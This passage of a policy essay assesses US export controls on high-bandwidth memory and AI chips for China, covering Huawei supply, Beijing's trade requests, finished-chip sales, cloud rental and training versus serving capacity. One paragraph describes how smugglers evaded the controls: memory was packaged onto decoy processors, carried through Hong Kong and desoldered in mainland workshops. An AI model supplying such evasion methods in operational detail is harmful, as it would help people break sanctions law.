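Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) also reports that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan for a finished 950DT card in September, while a 950PR cost a little over 80,000. The two cards use the same logic dies, so buyers would pay about three times as much for 2.5 times the bandwidth. The difference is about $25,000 per card, and four stacks at the broker's price would account for $16,000 of it.

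However, the 950PR became about 30% more expensive during 2026 even though it probably contains no HBM. The Business Times lists shortages of graphics processors, central processors, optical parts and cooling systems alongside memory. The memory shortage also isn't specific to China. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) attributes shortages across many industries to AI demand for HBM.

Training also uses some of the supply. Huxiu cites a report that DeepSeek plans to pretrain its next major model on 950DTs, starting as early as the end of 2026. DeepSeek can't serve customers with those chips while they are training the model.

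Beijing is responsible for part of the shortage. If 600,000 H200s really are waiting in Hong Kong, their combined bandwidth is about three quarters that of everything Huawei will make in 2026. Even the smaller number that is consistent with NVIDIA's accounts would add 10% to 12%. China could increase its serving capacity within weeks by letting the chips in.

Memory is probably the main limit on how many decode accelerators Huawei can make, but it explains only part of the shortage users notice. Some Chinese HBM has begun to arrive, though sources disagree about how much. Morgan Stanley says that CXMT started mass production in November, but Downing (2026) found later that month, in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume.

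### Are stacks easier to control than processors?

Supporters of memory controls point out that only three major companies supply HBM, all in the United States or South Korea, a close American ally.

But finished processors also come from few companies. NVIDIA designs most of them, and TSMC makes most of NVIDIA's. For both memory and processors, controls become difficult to enforce after the first sale. In Stan's account, smugglers had packaging firms in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach memory stacks to decoy processors like those of early 2025. The packages reached Hong Kong legally, and couriers carried them into the mainland in luggage and car boots. Workshops there melted the solder to remove the memory.

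HBM stacks are easy to smuggle this way. Each one is about the size of a fingernail, so the memory for hundreds of accelerators fits in a suitcase. An eight-GPU server is heavy and hard to disguise, though smugglers manage it. The Asia Society essay describes a $2.5 billion case in which relabelling shipments of servers from the American company Supermicro in a rented warehouse was enough to get around the controls.

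Processors have one advantage for enforcement. An accelerator runs software and connects to a network, so its maker could have it report its location, which a bare memory stack can't do. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require this kind of location check for exported chips.

Smugglers have to move a lot of stacks to make a difference to a country's serving capacity. Three million, enough for the 950PRs in the earlier calculation, would cost $12 billion at the broker's price, and many stacks crack or warp when workshops remove them. AI Frontiers suggests paying whistleblowers out of the fines, increasing BIS's budget by 60%, and having BIS warn packaging companies about orders that would leave the memory easy to remove. The warnings address the decoy processors most directly, but changing the rule so that a package with a lot of HBM and a trivial processor counts as memory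 would be better.

### What Beijing asked for

Chinese officials told experts in Washington in 2025 that they wanted looser controls on HBM, according to Dawn's *China wants US to relax AI chip-export controls for trade deal* (2025). UNN's *China wants the US to ease export controls on chips* adds that Vice Premier He Lifeng's team raised HBM in some of its talks with the US Treasury Secretary. The Decoder's *Huawei’s AI chip production reportedly faces a critical shortage of high-bandwidth memory* presents the request, which did not include lithography machines, as a sign of where China is weakest.

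Beijing may have asked for HBM partly because it seemed easier to get than lithography machines. Washington could relax the HBM rule alone, while lithography controls also involve the Dutch and Japanese governments.

The request is also better evidence about chipmaking than about serving capacity. China argued that the controls prevented its companies from making their own AI chips. One person quoted in Semafor's *China pushes for looser chip controls in US trade talks* (2025) called relaxing them "a gift to Huawei and SMIC". At about the same time, Beijing was discouraging companies from buying H20s, which would have brought in just as much fast memory, already attached to a processor. A government concerned mainly about serving capacity would have accepted both H20s and separate memory stacks. Beijing seems to want the stacks because they would let Huawei finish more chips.

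### Finished chips and rented ones

McGuire points out that the H200 contains HBM3E, which the United States doesn't let the same customers buy separately. In his scenario of 3 million H200s for China in 2026, the chips would have added 14.4 exabytes per second of memory bandwidth, almost four times as much as Huawei's output for the year. Sales on that scale would have made the control on HBM stacks nearly irrelevant to China's serving capacity, although it would still have held back Huawei.

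Chinese customers have ordered 6 million RTX PRO 5500s, which contain no HBM. Their combined memory bandwidth would be more than twice that of Huawei's 2026 output. If NVIDIA delivers only 1% of them, they will add bandwidth equal to about 2% of that output's total.

AI Frontiers argues that selling finished chips and blocking HBM stacks can support each other. The Trump administration allowed H200 sales partly to take customers from Huawei. If Huawei can't get enough HBM to meet demand, Chinese companies have to buy American chips, and Washington can later limit or stop the sales. This makes sense as an industrial strategy, but it increases China's inference capacity for as long as the sales continue. It also depends on Beijing's cooperation, which has been lacking so far.

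The Asia Society essay opposes the sales for the opposite reason. It argues that Chinese companies have already shown they can build good models with few chips, and that serving those models to the whole world is harder. Serving them takes a large number of decent accelerators, but not the latest ones. The H20's output with long contexts supports this.

Chinese companies can get around both kinds of control by renting chips, since neither the stacks nor the processors enter China. According to The Decoder, ByteDance relies on cloud providers in countries such as Malaysia for the best GPUs. When McGuire wrote in December 2025, US rules allowed Chinese companies to rent advanced chips but not to own them. The November 2026 rule on remote access closes some of this gap, regardless of whether memory or arithmetic limits the rented chips.

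Even under a complete ban on renting, foreign users could still use Chinese models, because DeepSeek publishes its weights and any company outside China can run them on its own hardware. V4.1-Flash handled 59.2 trillion tokens in one week of November on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to companies that host models. The daily average was about 11 times DeepSeek's own daily traffic in early 2025, and some of those tokens may have been processed on American chips. China itself has restricted this route for its largest models. Huxiu reports that new export rules for models with more than 2 trillion weights affect Moonshot's plans to sell Kimi K3 through Amazon's cloud.

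Controls on memory or arithmetic therefore limit how many people Chinese companies can serve from their own machines much more than they limit how many people can use Chinese models.

### Using both controls

Limiting only arithmetic or only memory stacks leaves a large gap. If the United States had limited only arithmetic, the 1.3 million H20s on order in April 2025 would have brought China 5.2 exabytes per second of memory bandwidth, a third more than Huawei's entire output in 2026. If it had limited only stacks, Chinese companies could have bought H100s and H200s with the stacks already attached. To reduce serving capacity, the United States has to restrict both the sale of stacks to Chinese chipmakers and the bandwidth of finished chips. The bandwidth ceiling for H200-class exports partly restricts finished chips, but at 6,500 gigabytes per second it still allows nearly twice the bandwidth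 of an H100.

Limits on arithmetic still matter for training. Huxiu judges Chinese hardware good enough for inference but unproven for training leading models, mainly because of communication problems and failures across 10,000 or more chips. HBM limits how many chips China has for serving, but weaker arithmetic, networks and software make training hard even with the chips it has. A lack of HBM therefore may not leave China able to train models but unable to serve them.

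The balance is also likely to change. Epoch AI expects the main limit on Huawei to start shifting from HBM supply to the performance of each chip by 2028. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process for Rubin. As CXMT makes more HBM, controls on HBM stacks will matter less and controls on the machines that make logic dies will matter more. Controls on memory equipment could delay that change. AI Frontiers calls for them to cover hybrid bonding tools and the servicing of lithography machines that China already has.

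Some critics would relax the controls instead. The analyst Paul Triolo, named in the Asia Society essay, has advocated ending those on memory chips altogether. Such critics argue that the restrictions led China to limit its rare earth exports, cost American chipmakers revenue, and pushed China to become self-sufficient sooner. According to the essay, however, China has pursued self-sufficiency since 2014, and SMIC's most advanced chips still cost 40% to 50% more to make than TSMC's. The critics are partly right about HBM, since the ban has probably sped up production at CXMT, but the ban has still left China with less HBM overall.

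Export rules can't stop developers from designing models that need less memory, as DeepSeek has done. Epoch AI points out that such advances would help NVIDIA's customers too. The advances could let China serve many more people without bringing it any closer to American capacity.
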